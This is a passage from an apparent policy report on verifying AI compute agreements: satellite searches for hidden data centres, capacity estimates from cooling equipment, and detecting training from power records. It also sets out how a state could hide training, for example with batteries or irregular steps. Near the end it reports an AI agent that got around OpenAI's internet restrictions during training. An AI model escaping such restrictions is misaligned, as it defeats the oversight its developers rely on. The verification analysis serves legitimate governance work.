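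Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the latest figure runs from 30 to 79 per cent, which leaves 21 to 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at sites not on the map.

Most of this missing compute is probably not secret, because Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the IT power of 96 mapped sites at 15.1 gigawatts. If the unmapped compute uses the same power per unit of compute, it draws about 18 gigawatts, enough for some 350 sites of 50 megawatts each. The jump in coverage between July and September also suggests that many sites were missing only because they had not been added yet. But the rest could include a secret site, and the coverage figure cannot show whether it does.

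### Searching a closed state

A closed state would not publish building permits, utility announcements or tax agreements. Analysts would lose their best leads and much of their early warning, because American permits often describe a data centre before anyone has cleared the land. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can say much less about a site's future without such documents, especially before construction starts.

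Searches in China have fewer records to draw on. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe a broad search of the country's main data centre hubs. Of the sites they reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger site. Their images of Horinger show demolished villages, new buildings and cooling towers. But they also used Huawei's documents to work out what kind of servers the site had, and a public disclosure to judge whether one building was running yet.

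These companies were not trying to hide. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) describes another Huawei data centre, a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower. Even in Xinjiang, a tightly controlled region, government documents analysed by the research group C4ADS (2026) refer to American and Taiwanese technology in data centre projects. A state that had signed a limit on compute and meant to break it would have good reason to stop releasing such material.

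Only three of the 60 or so largest sites on Epoch AI's map in July 2026 were in China. Either China has few very large AI data centres or analysts are worse at finding them there. American export controls on chips make the first explanation plausible, but Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about eight times the 81,000 that Cottier and Bye think are running at Horinger. Whoever has the smuggled chips is unlikely to disclose their location.

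### What makes a site harder to find?

Whether satellites can find an undeclared data centre depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical lower limit for satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size can fit into about 2,000 square metres but still needs large cooling equipment, such as an array of cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with an array of them is suspicious.

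The table combines their description with the earlier formula for the length of a training run, again assuming a utilisation of 40 per cent.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Work done in 29 days | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 10^26 FLOP | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10^25 FLOP | Unusually large for the size of the building |
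| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10^24 FLOP | Similar to a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10^23 FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

The right ceiling for an agreement depends partly on what satellites can detect. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review set ceilings, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. To exceed 10^26 FLOP within a month, a state would need a site that satellites should detect, but it could exceed 10^24 FLOP in the same time with 1,000 chips in a building that looks like many others. With more time, it could also reach 10^26 FLOP using fewer chips. For example, 10,000 H100s would take a little under ten months.

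The 10-megawatt limit comes from a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If a program examined 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests that images would be especially useful if inspectors could then visit the suspect sites. Without inspectors, analysts would have to settle each case with more images or other intelligence.

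A data centre on the same campus as heavy industry is harder to pick out, because factories also have big buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings by satellite, and that satellites are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI.

A site with its own power supply might not appear in an electricity company's records. But power plants are large too, and the turbines in Memphis revealed xAI's breach. Epoch AI expects almost all data centres to connect to the grid eventually, even those that start on their own power.

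Putting a data centre underground would hide the building, but the builders would still have to dig a large hole and remove the earth, as they do for a missile silo, and the heat would have to come out somewhere. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge seabed sites a less likely way to evade an agreement than underground or disguised sites on land. They expect satellite images to be most useful while a seabed site is being built or maintained.

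### Training spread over many sites

A state might also split a training run among several smaller sites instead of building one big one. Large companies already train models across more than one location. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says Google DeepMind used several data centres for its first Gemini model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* says Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were also trained on multiple clusters of chips. These examples don't show that a run can escape notice, because such clusters can themselves be very large.

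Training over the ordinary internet on many small groups of chips has made much less progress. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models this way, but with about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading models.

The main obstacle is communication. In normal training the chips exchange results after every step, so slow connections leave them idle. DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces this traffic. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) develops the approach further.

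The thousandfold gap is reassuring about small companies that pool spare chips, but less so about a state, which could afford far more chips and lay fast private lines between its sites. The groups of 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart warn about would each draw only about 5 to 8 megawatts, so a state might run many of them without any standing out from above.

Having more sites also gives a searcher more chances. If each of twenty sites has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, and the chances are independent, the searcher has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). If each site has a 2 per cent chance, the figure drops to 33 per cent. Finding one small data centre would not prove much, though, since there are thousands of lawful ones. The searcher would have to connect it to the other undeclared sites.

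MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international agreement to halt advanced AI development, is confident that illicit distributed training can be detected. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspecting one site could turn up evidence of the others, and that inspections together with other methods would make a secret operation highly unlikely to last. That argument is much weaker where inspectors are not allowed in.

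### What does an empty search show?

Suppose a checker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a hidden site, and a search would find such a site 70 per cent of the time. Out of 100 states like this one, 10 would have a hidden site. The search would find seven of these and miss three. It would also find nothing in the 90 honest states, so it would come back empty 93 times, and in three of those cases there would be a hidden site after all:

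3 ÷ 93 ≈ 3 per cent

If the search succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, it misses eight of the ten, and the chance falls only to 8 ÷ 98, or about 8 per cent. The checker has learned very little. In general, if p is the chance before the search and d is the chance that the search would find a site that exists, the chance after an empty search is:

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The remaining chance of a hidden site also depends on the starting estimate. If the checker starts at 50 per cent because the state has cheated before, the chance is still 23 per cent after the better search finds nothing.

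Repeating a weak search can help. If five independent searches, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, all found nothing, the original 10 per cent would fall to about 3.5 per cent, nearly as far as after one good search. But repeated satellite searches are rarely independent. If analysts mistook a data centre for a factory in March, they will probably make the same mistake in June. A different kind of evidence, such as a tip from a construction worker, would add more than another set of similar pictures.

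The hardest number to obtain is d. Epoch AI's 46 per cent is the share of compute on a map that is still growing, so it is a poor guide to the odds of finding a site that someone has tried to hide. A checker could measure d by asking analysts to find data centres whose locations only the checker knows, though this test would probably still overstate their success against a state that disguised its sites. The value of d would also vary with the size of the data centre, so a report that no hidden data centres were found means little unless it gives the smallest size the search could have detected.

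### Could a very large site stay hidden?

A very large site probably could not stay hidden for long. Transformer calls tracking multi-gigawatt data centres straightforward, since they can be half the size of Manhattan. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the typical time from concept to commissioning. Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, so they would pass over an 18-month project roughly 110 times, leaving about 55 usable images if cloud spoiled half. A big project also needs many workers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

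Attempts to hide a site can attract attention. China put domes over the new missile silos that analysts found in 2021, partly to hide them from satellites. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, the domes were so distinctive that researchers used them to find three more silo fields.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state is trying to conceal them. Some data centres are hard to recognise even though their owners are not trying to hide them. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Until then, a search that relies on spotting fans could miss such buildings, much as a search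 along railways might have missed Soviet missiles that travelled by road.

Analysts would probably find a gigawatt site within a year or two, but a forbidden training run could finish before they do. In the Federation of American Scientists' list of visible construction stages, the cooling equipment and substation come just before the site goes into service. Until then, analysts may see a large building that could be almost anything. If they recognise it only when the cooling equipment arrives, they might have a few months' warning or less before the site starts operating. A large training run could then finish within a month.

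## How is computing capacity estimated from images of a data centre?

Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in a satellite image, works out how much heat they can remove and therefore how much electricity the computers can draw, and then estimates how many chips that electricity could run. The power estimates are usually fairly close, but the compute estimates are much less certain because newer chips can do several times as much computing with the same power.

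SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also makes estimates from satellite images, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that it sells its model privately. Epoch AI publishes its method, so outsiders can check each step.

### From cooling units to power

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data centre whose computers use 100 megawatts has to remove about 100 megawatts of heat.

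Analysts begin by identifying the type of cooling equipment. Cooling towers have a few very large fans and cool water by evaporating some of it. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, such as the 24-fan units at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The researchers later found the mistake, but they might not have noticed an error that gave a more plausible figure.

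The analysts then count and measure the cooling units and their fans. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how much heat a unit can remove, based on its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their estimated combined capacity is 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan.

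A permit for the site offers a check, because it gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent. The permit gives a flow of water, though, and converting that to heat removed assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower. If it cooled by only 4.5°C, the same flow would remove about a fifth less heat.

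The next step is to convert heat into IT power:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates a whole facility's power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. The cooling overhead should lie between 1 and that multiplier, so the Omaha building's cooling towers could support at least 175 megawatts of computers.

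Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts each building's IT power at only 79 megawatts. Spare towers may explain part of the difference. At a similar Google site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, Epoch AI took water vapour from five of a building's seven towers as a sign that it was running close to full capacity. But five of the seven Omaha towers could still remove about 150 megawatts of heat, nearly twice 79. Epoch AI's general description of its method does not explain the rest of the gap. The permit therefore supports the cooling figure much better than the 79-megawatt estimate.

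### How large are the errors?

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, and images don't show how fast the fans are meant to turn. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. Its cooling estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it could obtain the true capacity. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

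These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI initially found larger errors and then adjusted the model partly to fit the same reference figures. A fairer test would use sites that the researchers had not seen when they built the model.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious range. An estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Epoch AI puts the three finished buildings at Omaha at 237 megawatts, so the range would run from about 170 to 330 megawatts.

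The errors would not necessarily cancel out when many sites are added up. Epoch AI assigns 79 megawatts to every building at Omaha, at Council Bluffs and at a third Google site in nearby Papillion. If that figure is too low for one building, it is probably too low for all of them.

### Checks against permits and power supplies

Analysts can compare the cooling estimate with the site's electricity supply. American air-quality permits usually list the backup generators and their size. In one notice, for example, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposes to let Westwood Solutions LLC install 24 two-fan cooling towers and more than 70 emergency generators. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can indicate the site's peak power. But the largest AI data centres increasingly have backup for only part of their load,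 and for those sites an estimate based on generator capacity alone would be too low.

Analysts can also use substations to estimate a data centre's power supply. In Memphis, the local utility said that a planned substation at xAI's Colossus site would supply 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists describes how an analyst who saw a third substation of about the same size could infer that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility later gave figures of 142 megawatts for the planned substation and 150 for the third, so the estimate was accurate. It depended on the utility having published a figure for a similar substation nearby.

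Epoch AI used six sources to estimate the power of each building at Abilene, including company reports, the cooling equipment and the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, including cooling and other losses, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Its estimates for the original Colossus site varied more, from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A range that wide could not show whether a site had exceeded a 300-megawatt limit.

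### Testing the claims about Colossus 2

Colossus 2, a newer and larger site in Memphis, has provided two tests of the method. In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI built it, announced that the site had reached one gigawatt. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. The gap was much larger than the method's usual error.

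SpaceX, which now owns the site, later gave detailed figures in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) compares them with the images. The filing describes two completed groups of chips and a planned expansion, which together would draw about 830 megawatts. Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, such as networking:

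830 × 1.14 ≈ 946 megawatts of IT power

By June 2026 the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900, 10 and 5 per cent below the figure in the filing, respectively. Epoch AI concluded that the company had completed the expansion on time. This agreement is encouraging, but the researchers knew the company's numbers when they made the comparison, so it was not a blind test.

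In January the images showed that a claim was too high, but a state under a compute limit would be more likely to claim too little. An analyst who sees 350 megawatts of cooling can be fairly sure that the site is not running a gigawatt of chips, but would find it harder to rule out cooling equipment that the images missed. Water-cooled chillers, for example, usually stand indoors, although the heat they remove still has to leave the building.

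### From power to chips

If a company discloses how many chips it has, analysts can calculate IT power from the chips and use the result to check the cooling estimate. Epoch AI considers this more reliable than starting from the cooling equipment, but the necessary figures are harder to get. Usually the researchers have to work in the other direction:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead)

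The overhead covers the rest of the server and the network. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses an overhead of 1.74, taken from the design of one Nvidia system. The true ratio varies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the original Memphis site at 139 megawatts in September 2024, when it had 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so if all the chips were H100s, the ratio was about 2. Someone who knew only the power and assumed a ratio of 1.74 would have estimated about 114,000 chips.

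The researchers also need to know which chips are in the building to use the formula. They normally infer this from the building's owner and opening date, using separate estimates of which chips each company was buying at the time. They allow three months between a chip's sale and its installation. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, they would assume a mix of two recent generations of the company's TPU chips. The estimate would not change if Google had filled the building with older chips, or put newer ones into an older building.

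Finally, Epoch AI converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. An H100 reaches about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in this format, roughly twice its speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip that is twice as fast as an H100 in one format may be less than twice as fast in the other, so an agreement that set limits in H100-equivalents would have to specify the format.

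Computing capacity can be misjudged even when a company discloses how many chips it has. Nvidia's data sheets usually give a speed that chips reach only when they can skip some of the arithmetic, which is twice their speed on most work. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, but companies often call a single B200 a "GB200". SpaceX's filing lists 110,000 GB200 processors drawing about 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts each. That is about right for one chip and its share of the server, so Epoch AI is probably correct to count 110,000 chips rather than 220,000.

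### Google's data centre at Omaha

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the Omaha site had 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. It projected that the site would grow to 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Power would rise by two thirds, while average compute per megawatt would nearly triple.

The table lists each building at the site separately. Epoch AI assumes that every building has the same power, so the differences in compute come entirely from the chips it expects each building to contain.

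| Building | Opening date | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The fifth building would supply ten times as much compute as the first using the same power. This is a forecast about buildings whose plots were still empty in May 2026. Epoch AI expects two more buildings only because Google has cleared enough land for them.

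Similar differences already appear in estimates for buildings that are running. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* (2026) puts that site at 237 megawatts, the same as Omaha, but at only 101,000 H100-equivalents, because its buildings opened earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Mesa* (2026) puts a site in Arizona at 290,000 H100-equivalents on just 183 megawatts. These differences come from what the researchers assume about the chips, not from anything measured from above.

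An estimate can change without a new picture if the assumptions behind it change. An older version of Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that the first two buildings had 108,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. The September version estimates 88,000 for the same month and the same power. Estimates for different sites may also not be comparable if they were updated at different times. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026), which dates from August, estimates 68,000 for a building that opened in November 2024, while the September version of *Google Omaha* estimates 48,000 for its counterpart with the same opening date. Epoch AI probably changed its assumptions about Google's chips between the two updates.

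The total for Omaha would be 120,000 H100-equivalents if all three finished buildings held chips like those in the first, and 333,000 if they all held chips like those in the third. An error in the power estimate of up to 1.4 times either way would widen the range to about 86,000 to 466,000. These are rough outer limits, and Google's purchases make the middle of the range more likely. A checker would have less information about a state that kept its chip purchases secret.

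The type of chip matters when checking a claim that a campus holds no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A campus at that limit would need nearly 200 megawatts of IT power with chips like those in Omaha's first building, but only 20 with chips like those projected for the fifth. A checker who did not know the type of chip would have to treat any campus above 20 megawatts as a possible violation.

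Newer chips also make small sites more important. A site that uses 10 megawatts in total, about the smallest that satellites can reliably pick out, has about 7 to 8 megawatts left for IT equipment after cooling and other losses. At the original Memphis site's power per chip, that supports only 5,000 to 6,000 H100s, fewer than Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents. With chips like those projected for Omaha's fifth building, the same site could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

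A state could also increase its compute by replacing the chips in existing halls. If Google put the projected chips into Omaha's three finished buildings, the site would have 1.2 million H100-equivalents, six times the present estimate, without using more power. Old halls might need new pipes or wiring, but they could look much the same from above.

### What images show well

Images show construction well, as at Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists says pictures of unfinished foundations may also reveal how many rows of server racks a hall will hold. Only two of the three zones at Huawei's Horinger site have the amount of cooling that AI chips need, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

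Opening dates are less exact. At the first Council Bluffs building, the cooling towers and generators were in place by the end of August 2024, but construction was continuing and the car park was almost empty. By February 2025, construction had ended and there were many cars. Epoch AI chose a date in between, November 2024. The researchers infer the type of chip partly from the opening date, so an error of a few months can also change the compute estimate.

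A fast-growing site may be larger than its latest estimate. Epoch AI warns that by the time a new image shows a site passing one gigawatt, its capacity could already be 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts.

Forecasts depend on companies keeping to their schedules. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026. It later estimated 490 megawatts of IT power for April 2026, or less than 700 megawatts for the whole facility.

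### What images leave open

An image of a finished hall does not show how many of its racks are in use. For Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of the buildings by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider district. If all of Huawei's own racks were in use, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of the estimated 81,000. Only someone with access to the building or its records could determine the actual figure.

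Images also don't show who owns the chips or who uses them. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. It lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business as users of Colossus 2, but it learned about the first two from announcements of their deals. Several companies can share a data centre, so even a perfect estimate of its capacity would not show how much compute any one of them had.

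Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data centre has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results since then suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power capacity. They were right about the type of chip, which Epoch AI still has to infer from other evidence.

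### Counting chillers and counting bombers

Photo interpreters studying the U-2 pictures of 1956 were looking for Bison bombers, the weapon in dispute. They could miss bombers at other bases or inside hangars, but they could count the ones they recognised without a formula to infer the number from other evidence.

An analyst who counts chillers has to estimate how much heat they remove, then how much power the data centre uses, how many chips that power can run and how much compute those chips provide. Errors at each step multiply. If the power estimate is 1.4 times the true figure and the assumed chips provide twice as much compute per watt as the real ones, the compute estimate will be 2.8 times the true figure.

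Cooling equipment has some advantages over bombers as a basis for estimates. It stays in place, so analysts can photograph it again and correct their mistakes. They can also test their conversions from cooling to power and computing capacity at sites whose owners disclose their power or chips. Those tests have mostly used American sites, though, and the conversions may be less accurate in a country that uses different cooling equipment and makes its own chips.

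Governments also had to make some inferences about bombers when they cared about the weapons on board. New START avoided this problem by counting each bomber as one warhead. Governments could similarly limit the megawatts of cooling at a site, regardless of how much computing the chips could do with the power. Such a limit would be much easier to check from above, but it would weaken with every new generation of chips. At Omaha's projected rate of improvement, a state could have ten times as much compute after four years without adding a cooling tower.

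## Can heat or power use reveal a training run?

Heat and electricity use can show that a data centre is working, but from outside the site they rarely show whether it is training a model. A fast electricity meter at the site could probably pick out a training run that nobody had tried to hide, but the operator would have to let someone install it.

### What a site could have done

Epoch AI's estimate of 199,000 H100-equivalents for Google's Omaha site gives a rough limit on how much training the site can do. With a utilisation of 40 per cent, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

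10^26 ÷ (199,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

The site could complete about 25 such runs in a year, but that capacity is no evidence that one took place. Google could have spent the whole year using finished models to answer customers' requests.

To set a firm upper limit, a checker would have to assume higher utilisation than usual. At 60 per cent, the run would take less than ten days. The formula is also based on 16-bit arithmetic, and training in the faster 8-bit format could roughly halve the time. The number of chips is uncertain too. At 40 per cent utilisation, the rough outer limits of 86,000 and 466,000 H100-equivalents for Omaha give training times of 34 days and 6 days respectively.

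The limit becomes tighter if the checker can show that the site was switched off for part of the year.

### Heat from orbit

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a working data centre has warm cooling equipment, much as the power plant at Noril'sk had steam over its lake. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. The image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active.

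One SatVu image covers 16 square kilometres, enough for a large campus. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) presents such images to investors as a way to find out when a new site starts operating. They could also help to check a state's claim that it had shut a site down.

The Rockdale site, however, is a bitcoin mine. Its chips do a different kind of computing from AI chips, but they also turn electricity into heat, so someone who saw only the warm chillers could not tell which kind of chip was inside.

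It is also hard to convert a thermal image into megawatts, because the camera records only a tiny part of the heat. A surface at 37°C radiates about 64 watts per square metre more than one at 27°C. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre has 10,000 square metres of cooling equipment, all of it 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings. The extra radiation is:

10,000 × 64 watts = 640 kilowatts

That is less than 1 per cent of the heat leaving the site. Fans carry most of the rest away as warm air or water vapour. The temperature of the equipment also depends on the weather and fan speed, so an analyst might see that a chiller was on but not know whether it was running at half or full capacity. Measurements at sites with known power use would help, but SatVu's articles give no conversion to megawatts.

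SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. Each image also captures only a moment, so an operator who knew when the satellite was due could stop the chips beforehand, though the operator would lose computing time while the equipment cooled.

### Hourly electricity records

Electricity records are continuous and, unlike overhead imagery, do not depend on the weather. A utility usually has them for each large customer, but a foreign checker would need the utility's help or a spy to get them.

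Training and inference need similar amounts of power, according to the research review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), but their demand varies differently over time. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so in hourly records it looks like a large factory running around the clock. Inference rises and falls with customers' requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training left about 3 per cent of the available power unused at its peaks, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

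Steady power demand is still weak evidence of training. A company can keep its chips busy overnight with inference that isn't urgent, such as summarising a large archive. A bitcoin mine can run steadily too.

Total electricity use is not a good guide either, because newer chips do more computing with the same amount of electricity. By Epoch AI's figures for Omaha, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 137 gigawatt-hours in the first building but only 14 in the planned fifth one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, derives an upper limit on how much computing an operator could hide within a given power record. In a later paper, the same researchers say total energy limits a cheating operator only weakly.

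### The rhythm of training

Much more frequent measurements can reveal a pattern that doesn't show up in hourly records. In an ordinary large training run, all the chips work on the same step and then exchange results before starting the next one. They draw about 30 per cent less power during the exchange. The cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference normally has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

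The pattern in power use is clearest close to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200. Their data include 930 genuine five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. With ten million readings a second, their method distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses a sensor at the chip, to check what an operator has declared. A checker who relied on such sensors would have to put them inside the servers.

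A single meter on the building's power supply would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether it could find the rhythm. Their program divides a five-minute record into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a frequency that stays strong from frame to frame, and allows it to drift slowly:

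score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A high score means a steady or slowly drifting rhythm is present. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for passive sonar, which finds ships by listening to them.

The program has to allow for drift in a run's rhythm because every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip can slow the whole run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of perfectly regular runs but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted moderately. The tracking program detected at least 96 per cent at every level of drift and gave false alarms in 1 per cent of the windows without a large run.

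The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. An hourly record averages over about 3,600 cycles, so the rhythm disappears.

These results come from simulated power records, because data centre operators keep the real ones private. Kimpson and colleagues based the training simulation on published measurements, but they had to design the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real records. The method might therefore do worse at a real data centre.

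### Hiding the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide a run, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of those settings, the program still detected the run in at least 95 per cent of the five-minute windows. The most effective trick was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid the run in up to 73 per cent of windows without leaving any chips idle. But it made training less efficient. In a test on a very small language model, the operator needed 93 per cent more compute to get the same result. The same increase would stretch a 15-day run at Omaha to about 28 days.

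A checker could watch for much longer than five minutes. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per window, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from all the windows. Within a day, the combined test detected 87 per cent of the runs that used this trick and wrongly flagged about one honest site in a thousand.

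The other 13 per cent may understate the risk, because the simulated runs had randomly chosen rhythms. The hardest to detect were between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles a second, and an operator who knew how the program worked could choose a rhythm in that range. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, watching for longer would not have helped.

A large battery could also hide the rhythm by supplying power while the chips calculate and recharging while they exchange results. The meter would then record a flat load, and the operator would lose no computing time. The battery would not necessarily look suspicious, because grid operators already want data centres to smooth out these swings. A second meter between the battery and the chips would reveal the rhythm, but the checker would need access further inside the site.

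An alarm would not prove that a site was training a model. Bulk inference jobs and the circuits that control a chip's power can produce a similar rhythm. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the program would detect those too, and the rhythm alone would not show how large a run was.

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), by Ko and Zhu, studies how the power swings from training can spread through a power system. A 30 per cent swing at a one-gigawatt site is 300 megawatts, so a sensor many miles away might register it. But the sensor would have to be on the same grid, usually in the same country, and the checker would have to separate the site's swings from all the other fluctuations on the grid.

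| Sensor | How often it measures | What it could show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a chip's power cable | 10 million times a second | Training, inference or non-AI work | Inside the server |
| Meter on the site's power supply | At least twice a second | A rhythm like that of training | At the site |
| Utility's records | Typically hourly | Steady or changing demand | The utility's records |
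| Thermal satellite | One image per pass | Which equipment is warm | None |

### Could outsiders have checked OpenAI's pause?

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an AI agent had got around the company's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot.

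If OpenAI had switched off whole data centres for those eleven days, a thermal satellite might have detected the chillers and transformers cooling down. But the pause applied to certain models, and OpenAI could have given the chips other work. The sites would then have stayed warm and used about as much electricity as before. They would have looked the same if OpenAI had broken its word and kept training, so a thermal image of a warm site would not have shown whether OpenAI had kept to the pause.

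OpenAI had plenty of other uses for its chips, including serving customers. It also used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in its new security measures, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this testing as "high-compute". If any of the testing took place during the pause, those models may have been using a lot of power while their training was on hold.

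A fast power meter at each site would have helped only if inference had replaced all the training. During an earlier pause, in August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Those smaller runs would have had their own rhythms of power use. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to recognise, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, which is a form of inference.

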